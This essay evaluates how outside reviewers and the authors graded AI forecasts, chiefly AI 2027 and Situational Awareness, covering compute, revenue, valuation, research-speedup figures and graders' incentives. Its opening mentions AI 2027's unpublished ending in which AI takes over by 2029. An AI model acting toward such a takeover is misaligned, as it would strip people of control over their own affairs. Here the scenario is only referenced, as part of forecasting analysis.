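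A comment Kokotajlo left under the essay around the end of 2022 shows that it is more closely connected to AI 2027 than it looks. He had an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over, with a technological singularity by 2029 at the latest. He worried that readers who expected powerful AI to take more than 20 years had found the published part plausible without noticing where it was heading. The same assumptions produced both the years he got largely right and an ending most readers would have rejected. His accuracy on those years is some reason to take the ending seriously, but it doesn't test the ending, because the published chapters stop before AI speeds up its own development.

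Collier called What 2026 Looks Like "frighteningly accurate" and asked how much that should change her mind about AI 2027. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the earlier essay covered the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. AI 2027 covers less time but more steps, including new kinds of AI design and an intelligence explosion, so he expected it to be harder to get right. His answer seems about right. The earlier essay's record is a good reason to read AI 2027 carefully and to trust it on where AI products are heading, but it is little evidence of how fast AI can improve itself.

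### What Aschenbrenner claimed

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expected the computing power used to train the best models to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and better algorithms to contribute a similar factor, so that "effective compute" would grow roughly tenfold a year. A third source of progress, which he called unhobbling, was harder to measure. It meant making better use of a model's abilities, for example by letting it reason at length or use tools.

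He based the rest of the essay on these trends and predicted that models would outpace most college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The largest training cluster would grow from about 100,000 top-end chips in 2024 to about a million in 2026. Open-source models would fade, the US government would start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

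Nathan Delisle audited the arithmetic in June 2025. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) covered a much wider range of claims in March 2026, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) gave eight verdicts that June.

| Claim | Delisle | Harris | Edison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025/26 | – | Benchmarks broadly met, but no "shocking leap" | On track |
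| Compute and algorithms each grow 3.2x a year | Roughly supported | Algorithms ahead | On track |
| Investment heads towards trillions of dollars | On schedule or slightly ahead | Ahead | On track (exceeded) |
| Open-source models fade | – | Missed | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Plausible if bottlenecks ease | Unresolved | Open |
| Government AGI project by 2027/28 | – | Response behind, deadline not passed | Open |
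| Intelligence explosion, 2027–29 | – | – | Pending |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage, 2030s | – | – | Pending |

### Delisle's arithmetic

Delisle started from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after training it with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half an order of magnitude a year from there gives

$$C(t) = 2.1 \times 10^{25} \times 10^{\,0.5\,(t - 2023.2)}$$

or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025. Grok 3 was above this line by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude, and Delisle's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below it. Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was 0.76 below, with about a sixth of the predicted compute. Delisle suggested that counting extra costs, such as communication between chips, might bring Behemoth up to the line. But GPT-4's figure would need the same addition, which would leave the gap unchanged.

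His estimate for algorithms has a more serious problem. Delisle multiplied together the gains from better training methods, models that activate only some of their parts at a time, and better data, which gave 3.5x on cautious assumptions and 10x on optimistic ones. He then spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4" and got 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

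GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, and Delisle himself used 2.3 years in his calculation for compute. With that period, the range becomes

$$\frac{\log_{10} 3.5}{2.3} \approx 0.24 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{\log_{10} 10}{2.3} \approx 0.43$$

and both ends are below the forecast. A commenter also doubted the training methods' share of the gain, because people often claim big savings for new methods that large training runs never adopt.

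Aschenbrenner may still be right about algorithms. Companies keep many of their improvements secret, and the AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that grades AI forecasts, cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improve by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. But Delisle's numbers don't support Aschenbrenner's claim as well as Delisle thought, and Edison relied on Delisle's audit to rate the growth of compute and algorithms "on track".

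Delisle found investment slightly ahead of the forecast, with four large technology companies planning to spend about $320 billion in 2025. The largest training clusters were behind. Aschenbrenner's forecast implied about 300,000 chips by mid-2025, and the largest training runs Delisle could verify used 100,000 to 150,000. Companies were buying enough chips but had trouble connecting, cooling and powering so many in one place.

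### Two evaluations with heavy AI help

Harris wrote the prompts and chose the framing. Claude did the substantive analysis using web searches, and Google's Gemini criticised it over two rounds. Edison warned readers that AI had probably generated more than 30% of the post's text and that Claude had helped gather the evidence for every verdict. Both disclosed their use of AI, but it makes their agreement less informative, because evaluations that rely on the same family of models may share its mistakes. Edison also took some evidence from Harris and Delisle, so the three evaluations are far from independent.

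One commenter on Harris's evaluation argued that an arms race with China was the essay's central claim and that there was no sign of one, since Chinese companies mostly copied American models and hadn't made a competitive chip. Another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive, but that their government was treating chips as an ordinary industry and even discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. Harris agreed that the evaluation had given the subject too little attention and added a section on it.

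The summary still credits Aschenbrenner with getting most of his specific claims about China right, including those on espionage. The AI Prophecy Index is more cautious about his claim that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years. In April 2026 it listed a conviction for stealing trade secrets and a campaign that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, but no known theft of a complete leading model. Successful spies would try to keep a theft secret, so "not yet testable" would be a safer grade than "right" or "wrong".

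### Did open-source models fade?

The only claim Edison graded "wrong" was that open-source models would fade while secret algorithms gave America a lasting advantage. By June 2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, whose weights Edison says anyone could download, were about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and much cheaper. DeepSeek had also made advances in model design.

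Edison acknowledged that Aschenbrenner may have meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which has come true. But Edison graded the broader claim because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their algorithms and weights like state secrets, which makes much less sense if anyone can download a model almost as good a few months later.

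A commenter replied that this was a miss but not a clear one, because open models were still far behind and investors were putting huge sums into the proprietary companies. Edison conceded that "open models will fade" and "secrecy gives a durable advantage" are separate claims, and that the first could be wrong while the second was unresolved. Investors' behaviour doesn't settle the second claim, because a company can earn a lot from being first even if others soon catch up.

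Grading the two parts of the claim separately is more accurate than either reading. The prediction that open models would fade was wrong, but the best models are still proprietary, as predicted. Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. At Aschenbrenner's rate of one order of magnitude a year, a six-month lead means about 3.2 times as much effective compute. If AI research later ran five times as fast, the same lead would mean more than 300 times as much. A small lead could therefore become decisive in the intelligence explosion he predicted, but nobody can grade that yet.

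Many Chinese models may owe part of their performance to distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Edison argued that this makes Aschenbrenner's mistake worse, since secrecy gives little protection if others can copy a model's abilities by using its answers. The argument is convincing as long as companies can't stop the copying.

AI 2027's self-assessment graded a similar fact very differently, calling the forecast of a six-month Chinese lag "basically right". The two verdicts are compatible, because AI 2027 had predicted a small gap and the other essay had predicted that open models would become irrelevant. But someone comparing only the labels would think the graders disagreed about the state of Chinese AI.

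### A hundred billion dollars of what?

Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The verdict depends on whose revenue counts:

| Revenue counted | Annual rate | Against $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | About $25 billion | Far behind |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, spring 2026 | About $45 billion | Behind |
| Harris's most generous figure, March 2026 | $60 billion | Behind |
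| AI companies combined, July 2026 | $100 billion | Met, roughly on time |
| Three companies' entire cloud businesses, 2025 | Over $270 billion | Far ahead |

Todd used the July figure in his comparison of forecasts. The last row comes from the AI Prophecy Index, which marked the claim as confirmed by adding up everything Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services earned.

This last method is plainly wrong, because cloud companies also sell storage and ordinary computing. The prediction would probably have counted as correct under this method on the day Aschenbrenner made it. Azure's revenue grew 34% to $75 billion in the year to June 2025, so it must have been about $56 billion the year before. Azure and Amazon's cloud business probably earned more than $100 billion together in that earlier year, because otherwise Amazon's cloud revenue would have had to nearly triple in about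 a year and a half to reach its 2025 total of $128.7 billion.

Delisle seems to have read the claim as being about a single company. On that reading nobody had reached $100 billion by the summer. The target was also higher than the trend behind it. Aschenbrenner started from about $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed that revenue would double every six months. Over the 28 months to June 2026, this gives

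$$2 \times 2^{28/6} \approx \$51 \text{ billion}$$

He had rounded up from the trend he described to get the number he published, so Harris's $60 billion was slightly ahead of the trend but 40% short of the published number. One of Harris's commenters thought that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially as it was only March, and Harris softened the wording.

A grader can avoid some of this confusion by recording where each figure comes from. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) sorts figures into six grades by source, from audited company accounts at the top to vendors' own classifications and outside estimates at the bottom. But a figure from a reliable source can still measure the wrong thing. Amazon's cloud revenue is audited but includes a great deal besides AI. The AI companies' figures are much closer to what Aschenbrenner meant, though they come largely from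 press reports.

### Saying in advance what would change a verdict

Edison also promised to state what evidence would change each of the eight verdicts, but did so for only four. The conditions are missing for investment, the government project and the two pending claims. Stating them in advance makes it harder for a grader to dismiss an awkward result later, and lets readers check whether the grader follows them.

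Edison called the claim about college graduates "on track" mainly because of benchmark scores, such as 83% on GDPval, a test of knowledge work. The verdict changes to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, models can't complete most entry-level office tasks without a person fixing their work afterwards. A model could keep its benchmark scores and still fail this second test, which is closer to what people want to know. Edison had not applied it in June.

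The condition for scaling is very lenient. Edison will mark the claim wrong if the next generation of models is more than one order of magnitude below the trend, or if a major company publicly gives up on scaling. Suppose training compute had grown by only 0.25 orders of magnitude a year since GPT-4, half of what Aschenbrenner predicted. By June 2026, it would have been

$$(0.5 - 0.25) \times 3.25 \approx 0.8$$

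orders of magnitude below the line, and the claim would still have been "on track".

Edison would reopen the verdict on open-source models if export controls or compute costs pushed them more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The gap was at most six months in June 2026. Even if open models had stopped improving then, the gap would have taken at least another year to reach 18 months, and longer for a second generation to confirm it, so it is very unlikely to change the verdict before the second half of 2027. Evidence that open models depend substantially on distillation, together with a lasting way to block it, could also reopen the verdict, possibly sooner.

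The condition for AGI was the hardest to write. Aschenbrenner had called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027. That phrase doesn't give a probability, and the claim is hard to prove wrong. Edison will still mark it wrong on 1 January 2028 if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. Edison promised to define "meaningful" before then, with readers' help. The definition could decide the result, since one based on how much code AI writes would be far easier to meet than one based on choosing and designing experiments.

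## How the verdicts and the graders' incentives compare

Verdicts on AI 2027 range from half the predicted pace to five months ahead of schedule, partly because graders checked very different amounts of the story. For example, FutureSearch (2025) tested a single assumption at five companies, while the AI 2027 Tracker labelled 53 predictions.

| Grader | Date | Claims | Rule | Headline verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
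| wingspan | July 2025 | 2 | Benchmark scores against forecasts | Perhaps half the predicted pace |
| Reviewer in *Checking in on AI-2027* | October 2025 | First chapter, plus early signs for late 2025 | None stated | Late by weeks |
| FutureSearch | October 2025 | 1 | Company-by-company check | Light evidence for slower progress |
| Creator of a Manifold question | Deadline end of 2025 | 3 | At least two must come true | Yes |
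| AI Futures Project | February 2026 | 15 numerical, plus descriptions | Pace multiplier, averaged by category | 65% of the predicted pace; descriptions mostly on pace |
| AI 2027 Tracker | April 2026 | 53 | Six status labels | 27 of 53 holding up |
| FutureSearch | April 2026 | Selected passages | Comparison with news reports, no grades | Many details "scarily close" |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Revised list | Pace multiplier | 70–90% of the predicted pace |
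| Mowshowitz | 9 November 2026 | 1 | METR's estimate against the story | Several months ahead |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | 1 | METR's estimate against the story | Five months ahead |

### SWE-bench Verified

AI 2027 forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Its authors judged that progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted, while the forum review *Checking in on AI-2027* called the result "remarkably close".

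They disagreed partly about the score itself, since the authors used 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and the reviewer used 80%. They also measured different things. The reviewer looked at the three points still missing when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September, and the authors looked at how much of the predicted rise had happened. By the authors' rule, even 82% earns only

$$\frac{82 - 72}{85 - 72} \approx 0.77$$

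and that ignores the missed date.

The starting score can matter just as much. When AI Digest opened its 2025 survey, the best score was 55.0%, and OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 71.7%. Epoch AI noticed that some respondents had still reasoned from the lower figure. The median forecast was 88% and the outcome 80.9%, so progress was 0.56 times as fast as predicted if one starts from 71.7%. Starting from 55.0% gives

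$$\frac{80.9 - 55.0}{88 - 55.0} \approx 0.78$$

The tracker's maintainer counted the AI 2027 claim as behind, citing the authors' figure of 74.5%. By August the authors had dropped the claim from their list as too old. The same prediction is therefore a near hit in one scorecard and missing from another, though nobody made an arithmetic mistake.

### Company valuation

In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 and $1 trillion in April 2026. Its authors have given both $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion for the end of 2026. As before, we can calculate the pace for any new valuation by dividing the months predicted by the months taken.

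The newest price comes from the stock market. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading on 19 November. If the story's company grows at a steady rate from April to $3 trillion in December, it reaches that value

$$8 \times \frac{\ln 1.75}{\ln 3} \approx 4.1 \text{ months}$$

after April, in August 2026. The table applies the same method to two earlier prices. The $840 billion is a Reuters figure from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

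| Price | Value | Same value in the story | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI share sale, October 2025 | $500 billion | June 2025 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33x |
| OpenAI funding round, February 2026 | $840 billion | About the end of January 2026 | 9.5/10 = 0.95x |
| Anthropic's first day of trading, November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | August 2026 | 16/19 ≈ 0.84x |

Counting in whole months makes the October figure lower than the authors' own 44%, but the change after that is large by either count. The authors ended their count on 31 December 2025, two months before a funding round that would have roughly doubled their grade for valuation. A given delay also lowers an early grade more than a later one. Being three months late halves the pace after six months but reduces it by only 16% after 19.

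In the spring, Lifland and a reader disagreed because one used private trading prices and the other used official valuations. Anthropic's listing removes that problem for one company, but the result still depends on which share price is used. The Straits Times reports that buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, and that trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At those prices, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, $2.0 trillion and $1.75 trillion within a day, which gives a pace from 0.79x to 0.89x.

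### The speed-up of AI research

The grades differ most on how much AI speeds up AI software research as a whole, which was graded at 17% of the predicted pace in February and five months ahead of the prediction in November. The authors had lowered their starting estimate before the February grade and switched to METR's benchmark analysis before the November one.

The tracker's maintainer used a stricter standard of proof, counting this claim as lagging until somebody published a clean demonstration. The authors used their best guess when a measurement was missing. Neither policy is wrong, but the maintainer's makes a hard-to-measure prediction look late even if it has come true, and the authors' lets the grade change whenever they change their minds.

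Mowshowitz wrote that progress was several months ahead of AI 2027, and its authors published their figure of five months the next day. He therefore didn't take the number from their post, but both verdicts come from the same METR report, so an error in it would make both wrong.

Cotra compared METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy rather than with AI 2027. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had written that week, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's more exact estimate of 1.9x falls just below the threshold and its rounded estimate of 2x meets it, so a yes-or-no rule gives opposite verdicts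 for a trivial difference. The difference matters less on a schedule like AI 2027's, where 1.9x and 2x are only a few weeks apart.

### What the authors have to gain

The nonprofit AI Futures Project has more at stake than any other grader. Much of its reputation depends on AI 2027, and it asks for donations on the same page that introduces the scenario as its first major release.

The AI Futures Project also campaigns for slower AI development, and a verdict that AI is on or ahead of schedule helps that case. According to its archive, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments slow AI down, on 9 July 2026, and proposals for American regulation on 5 August. The new grade of 70–90% followed on 16 August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Lifland and colleagues said the August update was late partly because of the policy work. In November,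 they wrote that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow down.

Jonas Vollmer, the group's chief operating officer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth $60 billion when Astral Codex Ten disclosed this in April 2025, and about 29 times as much after its first day of trading. If the fund kept its stake, it has profited greatly from the kind of growth AI 2027 predicted. But a pause would probably hurt that investment, and Vollmer did not write the February or August grades.

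Other incentives favour low grades. Forecasters who admit mistakes earn trust, and one reader of the February post told the AI Futures Project that grading its own predictions in public was "the most credible thing a forecasting project can do". It's also hard to tell whether the grades reflect self-interest or belief. People who sincerely expect superintelligence within a few years will want a pause, so the grades would be consistent with the policy advice even if the grading were honest.

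### Do the authors' grades lean?

In February, the forecasters graded themselves more harshly than their incentives would suggest. They chose averages of 58–66% over averages of 75–84%. They also gave themselves 17% on uplift, the claim that matters most to their argument, though measuring from their revised starting estimate would have given a much higher score.

Lifland and colleagues' treatment of public attention to AI is another point in their favour. After the August post, one author told a commenter that they should perhaps have left this category out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have given shorter timelines. This is a good argument about pace, and they could have used it to remove their worst result before publishing, but they didn't. The commenter replied that the authors' impression of growing public interest probably came from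 the sort of people they meet. An author then agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey over that impression.

Their forecasts also moved later during 2025, which made their campaign less urgent, and then earlier from April 2026, when Kokotajlo and colleagues reminded readers, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

The case for a lean is that the authors wrote the predictions, decided which ones to grade and by what rule, and later changed both. Four of these changes had a fairly clear effect:

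- Dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 raised the grade.
- Dropping the compute predictions for late 2025 probably lowered it, since most of them had been on pace.
- Lifland's use of private trading prices raised the grade for valuation.
- Inferring uplift from METR's study of Anthropic, instead of from surveys and trials, raised the grade for uplift.

Three of the four helped. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, at least three would have helped with probability

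$$\frac{4 + 1}{16} \approx 31\%$$

so the pattern is no real evidence of bias. The more serious problem is that the authors could see which way each change would move the result. They were more careful in August when they chose numbers for their forecasting model. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had done their best not to look at the output first, and admitted one exception, in which Lifland saw the results of a simplified version. The same precaution would suit the choice of which predictions to grade.

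Comparing the authors' 65% with other people's estimates doesn't suggest a strong bias either. wingspan's guess amounted to 50% of the predicted pace. A commenter on the October forum review thought progress was 20–25% slower than forecast, or roughly 80% of the pace. Another reader told the AI Futures Project that a review he had written in November 2025 would have translated to 75–80%. The 65% falls between these estimates, though all of them are rough.

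### What the other graders have to gain

FutureSearch sells its forecasting skill and had published a slower forecast than AI 2027's, so it would have looked good if AI 2027 turned out much too fast. In its October 2025 check, it leaned towards that verdict, for example by counting the AI 2027 authors' own move towards later dates as evidence for its view. In April 2026 it conceded a good deal, even though it had an interest in being right.

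But FutureSearch also benefits if the scenario does well. It says it co-authored the AI 2027 timeline forecast, while the AI Futures Project thanks it for "independent forecasting". It also has two forecasts on record, with medians of January 2032 and November 2033. Schwarz disclosed that the AI 2027 website carried only the January 2032 median, and that FutureSearch had left its full forecast, with the later median, off the site. A sympathetic grader could later pick whichever forecast is closer to what happens.

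The tracker's maintainer works on AI transformation and started keeping the record because many acquaintances outside technology had dismissed the scenario. One stated aim is to create urgency about making AI safer. The maintainer's headline of 51% counts every untestable prediction as a failure, which is stricter than those interests would lead a reader to expect. The bias is easier to see in the maintainer's emphasis on risks arriving before capabilities. This is the most alarming reading of the table, and it depends heavily on loosely worded predictions.

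The survey analysis has the closest ties to AI 2027's authors. Astral Codex Ten disclosed that Lifland co-founded AI Digest, which ran the survey, and still advises it. Epoch AI said at the top of its analysis that it wrote the piece with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and it thanked Lifland for feedback. Epoch AI described the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", which it considered at least partly right.

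Respondents with short timelines did no better than the rest in that analysis, so its results don't favor this worldview. The interpretation is less even-handed. Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to change their minds much after respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but when respondents underestimated revenue, it suggested that AI might be an even bigger deal than people thought. The revenue error was much larger, which justifies some of the difference. But excusing one miss and drawing a lesson from the other can bias an analysis even when all its figures are correct.

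Newman's position is harder to classify than his argument suggests. He reviewed a draft of AI 2027 and expects a technological singularity within a few decades, so he doubts mainly the speed. He made one clear error, which was to read the 17% as a measure of how much AI was helping. The error favoured his own side, and he corrected it publicly. Lunt wanted to be able to gloat, which is a motive to make safe predictions. But the list is dated, so Lunt can't quietly replace the predictions that fail.

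Market traders have the least distorted incentive in principle, because they gain only by being right. On Manifold, though, they win play money and must predict how the question's creator will rule. A trader who knows that the creator reads claims strictly can profit from that without knowing anything about AI.

The November verdict also depends on Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain or lose. The company decided what METR had to redact, and it sold shares to the public two weeks after the report came out. Evidence of fast internal progress might have attracted investors, or alarmed them and regulators, so it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred.

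Anthropic's redactions didn't stop METR from reporting what it believed. Under the terms it had negotiated, METR could state its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

The graders' interests seem to have affected their conclusions more than their marks. Most of them published at least one number that was inconvenient for them. Their interests show more in which result they emphasised and what they inferred from it.

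### Borrowed numbers

Several outside verdicts match the authors' own partly because they use the authors' figures. The tracker's maintainer checks labels against the authors' grades. Newman took his 65%, 17% and 80% from the February scorecard, even though he used them to argue for slower progress. Todd counted AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts based on the authors' estimate of 70–90%. In March 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project blog posted a grade of 70% that ChatGPT had produced and described as a modest upward revision of the authors' 65%.

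Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such agreement is worth. If $n$ graders are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI 2027's graders, but those who start from the authors' numbers must share the authors' errors to a large extent.

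The forum checks from 2025 are more independent, because the authors hadn't yet published a grade to copy. They also disagree more, though some of the difference between wingspan and the October reviewer comes from the extra months of data. Still, the disagreement suggests that later graders agreed on around two-thirds or three-quarters of the predicted pace partly because they had all read the same post.

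Personal connections are also common. The AI Futures Project thanks Cotra, Greenblatt, Mowshowitz and Newman, among many others, for reading drafts of AI 2027. It also thanks Adam Binksmith and JS Denain, whom Epoch AI thanked for feedback on the survey analysis. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her November post. People who comment on each other's drafts are likely to share assumptions, though reading a draft doesn't imply agreement. The AI Futures Project's list also includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for language models.

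Greenblatt's work informs both sides of the dispute. He co-wrote *Plan A*, and his private estimate of research productivity contributed to Kokotajlo's August figure for coding uplift. He also helped Cotra with the modelling in her post. Tadepalli's main objection to the November verdict also uses one of Greenblatt's models. If Greenblatt has misjudged how much computing power contributes to research, the mistake could affect both sides.

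### Making the grades easier to trust

Choosing the claims and the grading rule before the results are known removes most of a grader's freedom to shape the verdict, which is what causes suspicion. The State of AI Report does this better than most, and it also publishes its grading rules and a justification for every verdict. AI Digest also set its questions in advance, though it updated some of the starting values while the survey was open. AI 2027 did part of this in February by naming the measures it would check at the end of 2026, but it gave two very different targets for the time horizon.

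Published data helps readers who disagree with a verdict work out their own. In February the AI Futures Project put all its quantitative predictions and their outcomes in a public spreadsheet, so anyone who prefers a different weighting can apply it. The tracker's update histories let readers do something similar with labels. When the data is secret, the best substitute so far is METR's table of what it had to leave out.

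Few people have used outside judges. Metaculus staff wrote its questions with input from the authors, and the authors' two confirmed bets name other people to decide the result. One possible judge in Kulveit's bet is Mowshowitz, who read a draft of AI 2027 and already thinks reality is ahead of it. Kulveit agreed to the terms, so this doesn't disqualify Mowshowitz, but it shows how hard it is to find a knowledgeable judge with no connection to the forecasters.

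Graders can also refuse easy credit. In the two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Edison declined to count two claims, including the one about AI revenue, as wins despite favourable headlines.

The authors could easily report two averages each time, one for the original list of predictions and one for the current list. Readers could then have seen how much of the August rise from 65% to 75% came from faster progress and how much from dropping old claims. For the tracker, a second person could label the 53 predictions without seeing the maintainer's verdicts. If the two sets of verdicts differed on many of the 13 "emerging" claims, readers would know to ignore small changes in the headline percentage.
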